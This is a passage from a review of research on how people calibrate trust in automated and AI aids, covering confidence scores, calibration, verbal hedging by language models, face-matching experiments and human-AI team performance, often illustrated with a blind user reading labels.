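Three related studies tested how well people keep up with such changes. Participants saw images of blue and orange squares in a 51 to 49 ratio and decided which colour was more common, with advice from an automated aid. Across 300 trials, the aid's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues ran the first study, *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked participants to answer both before and after the advice, to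 measure switching directly. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) added feedback.

| | Right answers shown | Trust ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell, even when the aid improved | Participants' accuracy followed the aid's |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Stayed level | Switching and accuracy followed the aid's accuracy |
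| Holland and Neyedli | After every trial | Stayed level, but higher in the group that began with a perfect aid | Participants' accuracy followed the aid's |

Participants were more accurate with a better aid, though they apparently did not trust it more. This does not show that they made better use of it, because their accuracy would have followed the aid's even if they had never changed how they used it. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time alone and adopts the aid's answer in half of all disagreements would be right 85% of the time with an aid that is always right, and 60% of the time with one that is right half the time and whose errors are unrelated to hers.

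Switching is better evidence. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, the switch fraction rose by about 2 percentage points per 50-trial block as the aid improved and fell by about 3 points per block as it got worse. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant alone.

Even this change in switching does not prove that participants had noticed a change in the aid. When the aid is always right, the participant is wrong in every disagreement. When it is right half the time, the person in the example above is wrong in only 30% of disagreements. If people feel less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, they will switch more often with a better aid, whatever they think of it. Holland and colleagues asked about confidence only once every ten trials, so they could not compare participants' confidence in individual right and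 wrong answers.

Trust ratings did not follow the aid's accuracy when participants got no feedback, which is unsurprising. But the ratings also did not follow accuracy in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, where participants saw the right answer 300 times. Those who had begun with a perfect aid trusted the aid more throughout.

This persistent gap is hard to explain with any running estimate. By the end, both groups had seen the aid succeed on 75% of trials, so the gap should close under the Beta model with equal weights. It should reverse under an estimate that favours recent results, because the aid that had started badly was by then perfect. A lasting first impression fits better. Holland and Neyedli suggest that people who start with a reliable aid become complacent and stop examining its performance. However, the statistical test behind the gap appears to treat repeated ratings by the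 same person as independent evidence, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Feedback that leaves beliefs unchanged

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 participants to estimate the chance that an AI system's next answer would be right. A general statement such as "I can trust the automated system" may be too vague to reveal what people have learned. The researchers fixed the system's accuracy at 30% for ten grammar questions, 60% for ten travel-planning questions and 90% for ten questions about photographs. For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the right answer and gave a new estimate.

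Before each task, participants also said what they would believe after seeing one correct answer, and what they would believe after seeing one wrong answer. The researchers used these replies to work out each person's starting alpha and beta, and from those, how far each result should have moved that person's estimate. On average, estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

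An average of one half could mean that everyone changed their estimates by half the proper amount, or that people made the full change about half the time. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found something closer to the second pattern. After 67% of results, the participant's estimate did not change. When estimates did change, they moved by an average of 95% of the proper amount. That average makes people's reactions look better than they were, because it excludes the weakest ones, where the estimate stayed the same.

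People may also leave their estimate unchanged when their belief has shifted slightly. Someone who believes, based on 20 results, that the system is right 80% of the time should move to only 81% after another success, and she may not bother to adjust the slider. Biswas and colleagues stress that the data cannot distinguish this from a real failure to learn.

But some people never changed their estimates in 30 trials, and this left them worse informed. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by 29.5 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for everyone else. Both groups had started out about equally wrong and had seen equally surprising results.

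Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 or 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, arguing that a rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, since doing well at one task is often some evidence of general ability. But the carry-over is dangerous if an app's long record of naming tins correctly raises a blind user's trust in its reading of medicine labels.

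### Why equally accurate systems earn unequal trust

Users discover some kinds of error more easily than others. Suppose two apps each listen to 1,000 sounds for a deaf user, and 50 of the sounds are knocks at her door.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Knocks reported (of 50) | 30 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 20 |
| Sounds classified correctly (of 1,000) | 980 | 980 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 100% | 71% |

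Both apps are 98% accurate. The user discovers each of App B's false alarms when she opens the door and finds nobody there, but she may never learn about the 20 visitors App A missed. The accuracy she observes for App A will be close to perfect, and she will probably trust it more, even though it missed 40% of her visitors.

An app's precision is the share of its alerts that are real, and its recall is the share of real events that it reports. In *How Good Is 85%?* (2015), Kay, Patel and Kientz developed a survey to measure how much weight people give each in a particular application, because a single accuracy score does not show whether users will find a system acceptable.

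Meyer, who studies warning systems, separated two ways of depending on an alarm: acting when it sounds and carrying on as normal when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms weakened both responses, though one would expect them to weaken only the first. Misses appeared to weaken only people's willingness to depend on silence.

The pharmacists' reactions also depended on whether the system had contradicted them. In one part of the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the system responded only if its result differed from the pharmacist's decision. Trust fell by different amounts after the same mistake, in which the system judged the right pills to be wrong. It fell by 18.1 points when the pharmacist had accepted the pills and the system objected, and by 10.8 points when the pharmacist had also rejected them and the system gave no response, although the second figure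 is uncertain because there were few such cases. An unnecessary objection is also one of the system's less dangerous errors, since the pharmacist only has to check the pills again, while a wrongly accepted pill may reach a patient.

Predictability also affected trust in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, which compared software agents that worked alongside people in real time. Participants gave clearly higher trust ratings to the more predictable of two highly reliable agents, but predictability made no detectable difference between two unreliable agents.

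Errors on easy cases may be especially harmful to trust, since a system that fails on them seems unlikely to manage anything harder. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that automated aids lost more trust when they failed on tasks people could easily do themselves. More recent evidence is mixed. Anthis and colleagues cite two experiments in which people gave lower estimates of a system's accuracy after errors on easy tasks. In their own experiment, however, average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

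Heuer and Breiter interviewed 15 people who had used three image classifiers, which sorted small photographs into ten categories and were right 51%, 65% and 83% of the time. Several said that calling a cat a dog was a less serious error than calling it an airplane. All 15 had some training in machine learning, so they may have taken a plausible error as a sign that the classifier had learned something about animals.

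Heuer and Breiter suggest that developers could show users that a system is accurate by training it to make plausible errors. This could easily backfire for someone who cannot see the object. If an app calls a tin of soup an airplane, a blind user knows it is wrong, but if it calls mushroom soup chicken soup, she has no reason to doubt it. In 93% of its errors, the pill recognition system that Kim and colleagues tested mistook one medicine for another of the same colour and shape.

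## What confidence scores add to a track record

A user who knows that her app reads 80% of labels correctly should expect about 20 errors in the next 100 readings, but she can't tell from that figure which readings will be wrong. If checking every label is too much work, she can only check the ones where an error would do the most harm. With a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely a particular output is to be right, she could also identify which readings to doubt.

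### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right. For example, 80% of the outputs with a score of 80% should be right. The three apps below make the same 100 readings, 80 of them right, and differ only in the scores they attach.

| Readings | Right | App A's score | App B's score | App C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from sharp photos | 38 (95%) | 95% | 99% | 80% |
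| 40 from slightly blurred photos | 32 (80%) | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| 20 from badly blurred photos | 10 (50%) | 50% | 80% | 80% |

App A's scores are calibrated. App B is overconfident, with an average score of 94%. App C gives every reading a score of 80%, which is also calibrated because 80% of its readings are right, but doesn't help find the errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* with a constant score of 60%. Such scores lack discrimination, the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones.

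The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for useless scores and 1 for perfect ones. Apps A and B both reach 0.76 because they rank the readings in the same order, while App C is at 0.5. Yona and colleagues report that language models typically reach 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions.

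Suppose a check causes one unit of trouble and an error causes ten. The user should then skip the check only when a reading has more than a 90% chance of being right. If she takes the scores at face value, with App A she checks 60 readings and acts on 2 wrong ones, for a total of 60 + 20 = 80 units. With App C she checks all 100 readings, for a total of 100 units. With App B she checks only 20 and acts on 10 wrong ones, for a total of 20 + 100 = 120 units. App B's overconfident scores therefore leave her worse off than App C's uninformative ones. But if she knew that the readings App B scores at 95% are right only 80% of the time, she could do as well as with App A.

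### Whether people act on scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants had 20 practice cases and then 40 real ones, and after each case they learned whether they and a model had been right. Half also saw the model's well-calibrated confidence score, expressed as how many times out of 10 it was correct on similar people.

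Participants who saw confidence scores followed the model more often when its confidence was high, particularly above 80%, while those who saw no scores followed it about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had this effect even on participants who decided whether to hand a case over to the model without seeing its answer. But they did not detectably improve the accuracy of final decisions.

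Zhang and colleagues explain this by the fact that people and the model did badly on the same cases. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model's confidence was high, participants mostly agreed with it already, so following it more often changed few answers. When its confidence was low, their own answers were no better than the model's. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement, since only 36 people saw scores and 36 did not.

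A low confidence score is useful only to someone who has a better alternative. A blind user often has one if she can reach a sighted person, who can read the label directly rather than from a blurred photo.

Confidence scores seem to matter less in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, the larger follow-up to the speed-dating experiments. Half of the participants saw a model with scores all between 50% and 80%, and the other half saw one with scores all above 80%. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each kind of information changed participants' responses after they had seen the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases.

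| | Estimated chance that predictions are right | Switch fraction | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rather than low confidence scores | 0.56 | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10, possibly zero |
| Observed accuracy of 95% rather than 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, especially if the stated accuracy was also high, but did not make them follow the predictions more often. The researchers suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suggest that people switch to a prediction only once their belief in it passes some threshold, and that the higher scores may not have raised belief that far.

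The range of scores each participant saw helps reconcile the two experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw scores from 50% to 100%, so they could tell the model's strong predictions from its weak ones. Each participant in the speed-dating experiment saw a narrower range. The speed-dating results show that people rely on a model only slightly more when it gives high scores to everything, but they give little evidence about whether people use scores to choose between outputs.

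### Learning what a score means

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct misleading scores. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then named one colour as the most common and gave a confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged only whether the AI was right, and found out immediately. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the score was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, so anyone who ignored the scores would also be right about half the time.

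Each participant saw one of four kinds of score. The typical scores below are medians, calculated from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used.

| Kind of score | Typical score when the AI was right | Typical score when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
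| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

With the first three kinds, participants only had to find the score above which the AI was usually right, and most of them did. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the last ten trials.

The reversed scores were much harder to learn. Participants began below chance because they took high scores as a good sign, and 44% never learned, meaning they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

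Li and Steyvers describe what participants believed with an equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's confidence score and v is the perceived accuracy, the participant's estimate of the chance that this answer is right. The equation converts both into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

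The other two symbols describe the participant. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers her estimate whatever the score. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly she responds to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. If w is zero, she ignores the scores, and if w is negative, her estimate falls as the score rises.

After each trial, the participant compares the result with her estimate. The result, g, is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and her prediction error is δ = g − v. She then adjusts both quantities:

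new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates, α_b and α_w, control the size of the adjustments, and each has one value for the AI's successes and another for its errors. This model has a separate level of trust for each confidence score, whereas the Beta model has a single level overall.

On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a score of 50% to mean about 65%. Suppose a participant with these values sees a score of 70% from the overconfident AI. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so her own log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 1.19, which makes v about 77%.

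The AI turns out to be wrong, so δ is −0.77. In this condition, the average learning rates after an error were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Her b falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.25, and her w falls slightly, to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.66. Next time, her estimate will be 69% for a score of 70% and 56% for a score of 50%.

By the end, average b had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one, so participants had corrected for both biases. With reversed scores, average w was −2.15 among those who learned and 0.01 among those who didn't. The second group had apparently stopped using the scores without realizing they were reversed.

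Judging a real recognition app would be much harder. Participants had immediate feedback on every trial and no task except judging the AI. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, and the best possible strategy would have been right 97% of the time. Even the normal scores were badly calibrated. The distributions imply that answers scored 60% were right about 96% of the time, compared with about 1% for the overconfident AI. People can notice a difference that large within a few trials. If answers scored 60% are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as they usually are with real systems, users learn much less from each result.

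### Confidence in words

An app that speaks its answers can also express confidence in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted language models to include such expressions in their answers to exam questions. When GPT-4o, then a leading model, expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

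An expression of doubt may also be a weaker warning in one language than in another. Bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer when it was in Japanese, a language in which hedging is routine. Leaving out any expression of confidence also affects reliance, because people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that matching the wording to the model's confidence brought people's confidence in answers closer to the models' true accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

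The effect may be small, however. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some answers came with a high or low confidence rating, expressed as a label, a percentage or a phrase. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap was not detectably larger when the rating was a percentage, even though the two percentages were 85% and 30%.

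Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest people don't agree on what confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. That belief would be dangerous for someone deciding whether to check a device's reading of a medicine label.

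*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closer to a blind user's situation, because most of its 210 participants could not see what the AI had done. They judged moves from recorded puzzle games in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, picked one and placed it. Participants read the AI's message and said whether they would accept the move. Only 36% of the moves were right.

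| What participants had | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

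With the original message alone, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because people could compare it with the piece they wanted. When wrong moves also came with expressions of doubt, people did better still, about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers could place these expressions accurately only because they knew the right answers.

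Flags based on the model's own uncertainty worked much worse. Of the flagged moves, 69% were wrong, hardly more than the 64% expected from flagging moves at random. People became more suspicious of correct moves and were no better at telling right from wrong than people who had only the description.

Poelitz and colleagues also found that look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' uncertainty. An app may therefore give a high confidence score even when it mistakes mushroom soup for chicken soup.

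All of these studies used written messages, so they can't show whether people notice a spoken "probably" as readily as a written one, or whether they still notice it after hearing it hundreds of times.

### What a user can learn without feedback

A user who never learns the right answers has no value for g in Li and Steyvers' equations. She can't calculate a prediction error, so b and w stay where they started. She will keep reading a score of 50% as 65%, or as whatever she first assumed, no matter how many scores she sees.

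Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested people in this position. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Most thought the scores were about right. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, less than the third expected from guessing.

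They then acted on this belief. On 30 more photographs, people adopted the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time, the calibrated AI's 57% and the underconfident AI's 40%, although all three were equally accurate. The calibrated AI improved participants' accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the other two by about 7.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how the AI's scores were biased and gave feedback during practice. About three-quarters then described the bias correctly, but this is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, since they only had to remember what they had read. Knowing about the bias didn't help either. People with the overconfident AI now adopted its advice only 46% of the time, and their accuracy still improved by just 8 points. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, even though the answers were as accurate as before.

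Without feedback, a user can still learn when her app's scores tend to be low. She may notice that they drop in dim light or when the label curves away from the camera, and take another photo. If the scores discriminate well, this should help her even if they are badly calibrated. But she can't tell whether they do, because she can't distinguish a confident error from a confident right answer.

She also can't work out the app's accuracy from its scores. The average of calibrated scores equals the accuracy, so App A's average of 80% would be a good estimate. App B makes exactly the same errors, but its average of 94% would look just as believable.

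Occasional feedback, such as she gets from opening a tin, helps only slowly because she needs a separate record for each level of confidence. If readings with a score of 99% were right only 95% of the time, she would still have a 36% chance of seeing 20 in a row without an error. It would take about 60 correct readings in a row to make a true rate of 95% or lower unlikely. Even then, she would know how accurate readings with that score are for tins, but not for medicine bottles.

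## Whether trust leads to good decisions: evidence from face matching

Trust in a system is useful only if it helps people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Face matching, or deciding whether two photographs show the same person, is a good test because the user can see all the evidence and still often gets the answer wrong. With unfamiliar faces, ordinary people misjudge 10% to 30% of pairs. Professionals may be no better. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) cites a test in which passport officers did only as well on average as untrained people, with individual scores from 57% to 95%.

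### Working with a 95% accurate aid

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 Americans to judge 40 pairs of faces alone and then 40 more with an automated aid. The aid's verdict, "same" or "different", appeared below the photographs. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the aid was right 95% of the time. They had taken its verdicts from a real algorithm and added errors so that it got two pairs wrong in each set of 40. Apart from three examples before they used the aid, participants never learned the right answers.

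Before using the aid, participants rated their trust in it at 7.5 out of 10 on average, and their confidence in their own ability at 5.9. They were right 82.2% of the time alone and 91.3% with the aid. The aid helped them, but they would have scored 95% by always copying its answers.

The published averages imply that a typical participant corrected about 1.1 of the aid's two errors but overruled about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers. She therefore got about 1.5 fewer answers right out of 40 than if she had always followed the aid.

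People who trusted the aid were better at accepting its right verdicts but worse at rejecting its wrong ones. Beforehand, 130 participants said they trusted the aid to help them and 30 said they didn't. The median improvement was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who didn't. On the pairs that the aid misjudged, both groups were right about 78% of the time when they worked alone. When they saw the aid's wrong verdict, this fell to 53% for those who trusted it and 67% for those who didn't. The difference between 53% and 67% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and each person saw only two such errors.

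Fifteen people scored 100% with the aid. They had averaged 86% alone, so they were fairly good at the task, but luck probably helped too. Three other participants had scored 100% alone, but each made one to three errors with the aid.

### The cost of overruling a good aid

Suppose a border officer checks 400 pairs of faces with an aid that is right 95% of the time. Alone, she is right 75% of the time. The aid gets 380 pairs right and 20 wrong. If her errors are unrelated to the aid's, she will initially disagree with it on 110 pairs, and the aid will be right on 95 of them. If she keeps her own answer on 38 of those 95, she overrules a tenth of the aid's 380 right answers. The table shows how well she does depending on how many of the aid's errors she corrects.

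| Right answers overruled (of 380) | Errors corrected (of 20) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 38 | 0 | 85.5% |
| 38 | 15 | 89.25% |
| 38 | 20 | 90.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 95% |

She would need to correct 38 errors to make up for the right answers she overruled, but the aid makes only 20. Even if she corrects all 20, she can overrule at most 20 of the aid's right answers (about 5%) without doing worse than the aid.

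In general, let a be the aid's accuracy, u the share of its right answers that she overrules, and k the share of its errors that she corrects. Her final accuracy is:

a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × k

This is higher than a only if:

k / u > a / (1 − a)

To beat a 95% accurate aid, a user must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one. Participants in the 2024 experiment rejected about 56% of wrong verdicts and 7% of right ones, a ratio of about 8. They could tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but not well enough to beat the aid. The best face-recognition algorithms are more than 99.9% accurate on high-quality images, and at 99.9% the required ratio is 999.

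### How a verdict changes people's judgement

Carragher and Hancock had found the same pattern in five earlier experiments with British participants, who judged 84 pairs of faces alone and 84 with an aid. Control groups judged both sets alone and did not improve.

| Aid | Aid's accuracy | People alone | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
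| Accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

With every aid, people closed only about a third to a half of the gap between their own accuracy and the aid's. Neither the similarity score nor the stated accuracy had a detectable effect.

Most surprisingly, people became less accurate on easy pairs when the aid mislabelled them, and they also overruled many of its right answers. Carragher and Hancock had expected participants to correct the aid's errors and outperform it on these pairs, because at least 89% of people had judged each one correctly when working alone.

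People's errors also overlap with the algorithm's. The more similar the algorithm rated the faces, the better people did on matching pairs (a correlation of 0.56) and the worse they did on non-matching pairs, though the second relationship was weaker (−0.27). The border officer would therefore probably catch fewer of the aid's errors than if her own errors were unrelated to them. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that if the errors of a person and an AI are too strongly correlated, no way of combining their answers can beat the better of the two.

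In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed that people become less accurate when a pair of faces is wrongly labelled "same" or "different". They suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this explanation with 343 volunteers, who rated how sure they were that each of 12 pairs showed the same person. Some saw no labels, while others saw labels that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no real information.

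| | Labelled "same" | Labelled "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs judged the same | 72% | 66% |
| Non-matching pairs judged the same | 25% | 17% |

Howard and colleagues analysed these answers with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each pair gives a person some impression of similarity, and that she answers "same" if the impression is strong enough to pass a threshold, known as her criterion. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between her average impressions of matching and non-matching pairs, in standard deviations:

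d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of matching pairs she judges to be the same, F is the share of non-matching pairs she judges to be the same, and c is her criterion. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Labels did not seem to distract people from the faces, since people could tell faces apart as well with labels as without them. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" labels, and these differences could easily be due to chance. However, people needed less similarity to answer "same" when the label was also "same". Their criterion was 0.05 with "same" labels, compared with 0.27 with "different" labels.

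Changing the criterion was a mistake here because the labels were uninformative. With a 95% accurate aid, people should change it far more. An officer who is right 75% of the time alone has a d′ of about 1.35. Her best criterion would be about −2.2 when the aid's answer is "same" and 2.2 when it is "different". She would then overrule only 0.2% of the aid's correct answers and correct about 7% of its errors. Her final accuracy would be 95.1%, so even if she used the evidence perfectly, she would barely improve on the aid.

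Real participants do much worse than this. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) compared data from the five British experiments with statistical models of how efficiently people might combine their own judgement with an aid's. The participants' results were closest to the least efficient models.

In Howard and colleagues' study, volunteers' stated trust did not predict how strongly labels influenced them. More volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than distrusted a computer's (8%), yet labels from the two sources had almost the same effect. This is only weak evidence that trust plays no role, however, because similar shares said they trusted each source (53% and 56%).

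A confidence score can also change how similar two faces seem. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a photograph of a criminal with three possible matches. They thought the face with a high confidence score looked most like the criminal, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

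### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. They measured this by subtracting a person's self-confidence rating from her trust rating. Someone who rates her trust in an aid at 7 should tend to use it if she rates her self-confidence at 5, but not if she rates her self-confidence at 9. This resembles the idea that users compare a model's score with their own.

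Carragher and colleagues tested this account by measuring how much of the possible improvement each person achieved. For example, someone who got 26 out of 40 pairs right alone and 33 with the aid achieved half of it. Trust minus self-confidence correlated at 0.32 with this measure, compared with 0.18 for trust and −0.17 for self-confidence. The difference predicted improvement better than either rating did, as the account implies, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

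The subtraction may work partly because some people give high ratings to everything. People who rated their trust highly also tended to rate their self-confidence highly, and subtracting one rating from the other removes this shared tendency.

Relying on the aid improved people's scores because the aid was more accurate than almost all of them. The same reliance on a poor aid would have lowered their scores. Lee and Moray's rule produces good decisions only if people's self-confidence reflects their ability, and here it did not. Self-confidence correlated at only 0.09 with accuracy when working alone, which is indistinguishable from zero. After the first 40 pairs, participants thought they had got 64% right, but they had got 82%.

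An overall rating also can't explain why someone follows an aid on one pair of faces and overrules it on the next. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) therefore measured confidence on each pair. Their 129 participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds, judged whether they showed the same person, and said whether their answer was a guess, probably right or definitely right. They then saw the verdict of an aid they knew was 92.3% accurate, and gave a final answer.

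| Confidence in first answer | First answers that were right | Switched to the aid when it was right | Switched to the aid when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57% | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 63% | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 74% | 7% | 7% |

The switching figures are shares of all pairs, including those where the participant already agreed with the aid. When participants disagreed with the aid, they switched roughly 70% of the time after a guess, a little over 40% after "probably" and about a quarter after "definitely".

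Self-confidence therefore affected reliance as Lee and Moray's account predicts, but people gave it too much weight. Even when they answered "definitely", they were right much less often than the aid. If their errors were unrelated to the aid's, the aid was right in about 81% of the disagreements in which they felt certain. They would have done best to switch to the aid's answer every time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, about half the improvement they would have gained by always following the aid.

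People seem to follow an aid more when they find the task harder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces were masked. This helps only if the aid matches masked faces more accurately than people do.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

The same shortfall appears in many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

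A person and an AI together outperformed either alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The face-matching experiments with accurate aids fit the second pattern.

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answer every time. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors it made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

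A newer synthesis covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and read the studies and extracted the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes, but the conclusion matches that of the earlier review, which covered almost entirely different studies.

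Results varied widely between experiments in both syntheses, so neither average can predict what will happen with a particular device. The 2024 review also left out tasks that either the person or the AI could not do alone. Reading a printed label is such a task for many blind people.

### When a poor aid is worse than none

An inaccurate aid can make people's decisions worse. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments and estimated that an aid must be right about 70% of the time before people do better with it than without it. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) analysed 12 studies more formally in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They estimated a threshold of 65%, but the plausible range, from 39% to 72%, is too wide to support a precise cut-off.

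The threshold should also depend on how good the user is alone. Suppose she is right a share h of the time alone, and switches to the aid's answer in a share s of disagreements without being able to tell when it is right. Her accuracy then changes by:

s × (a − h)

By this formula, an aid helps a person only if it is more accurate than they are. With a 55% accurate aid, someone who switches in half of all disagreements would lose 10 percentage points of accuracy if they are right 75% of the time on their own, but would gain 2.5 if they can only guess between two answers.

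Carragher and Hancock tested an aid that was right 54.8% of the time. Participants who knew its accuracy scored 73.9% alone and 73.6% with it. Others, who knew only that it would be right on "most" trials, scored 76.0% alone and 75.0% with it. Neither drop was statistically significant. People apparently noticed that the aid was poor even when nobody told them, perhaps because it made errors on pairs they could easily judge themselves.

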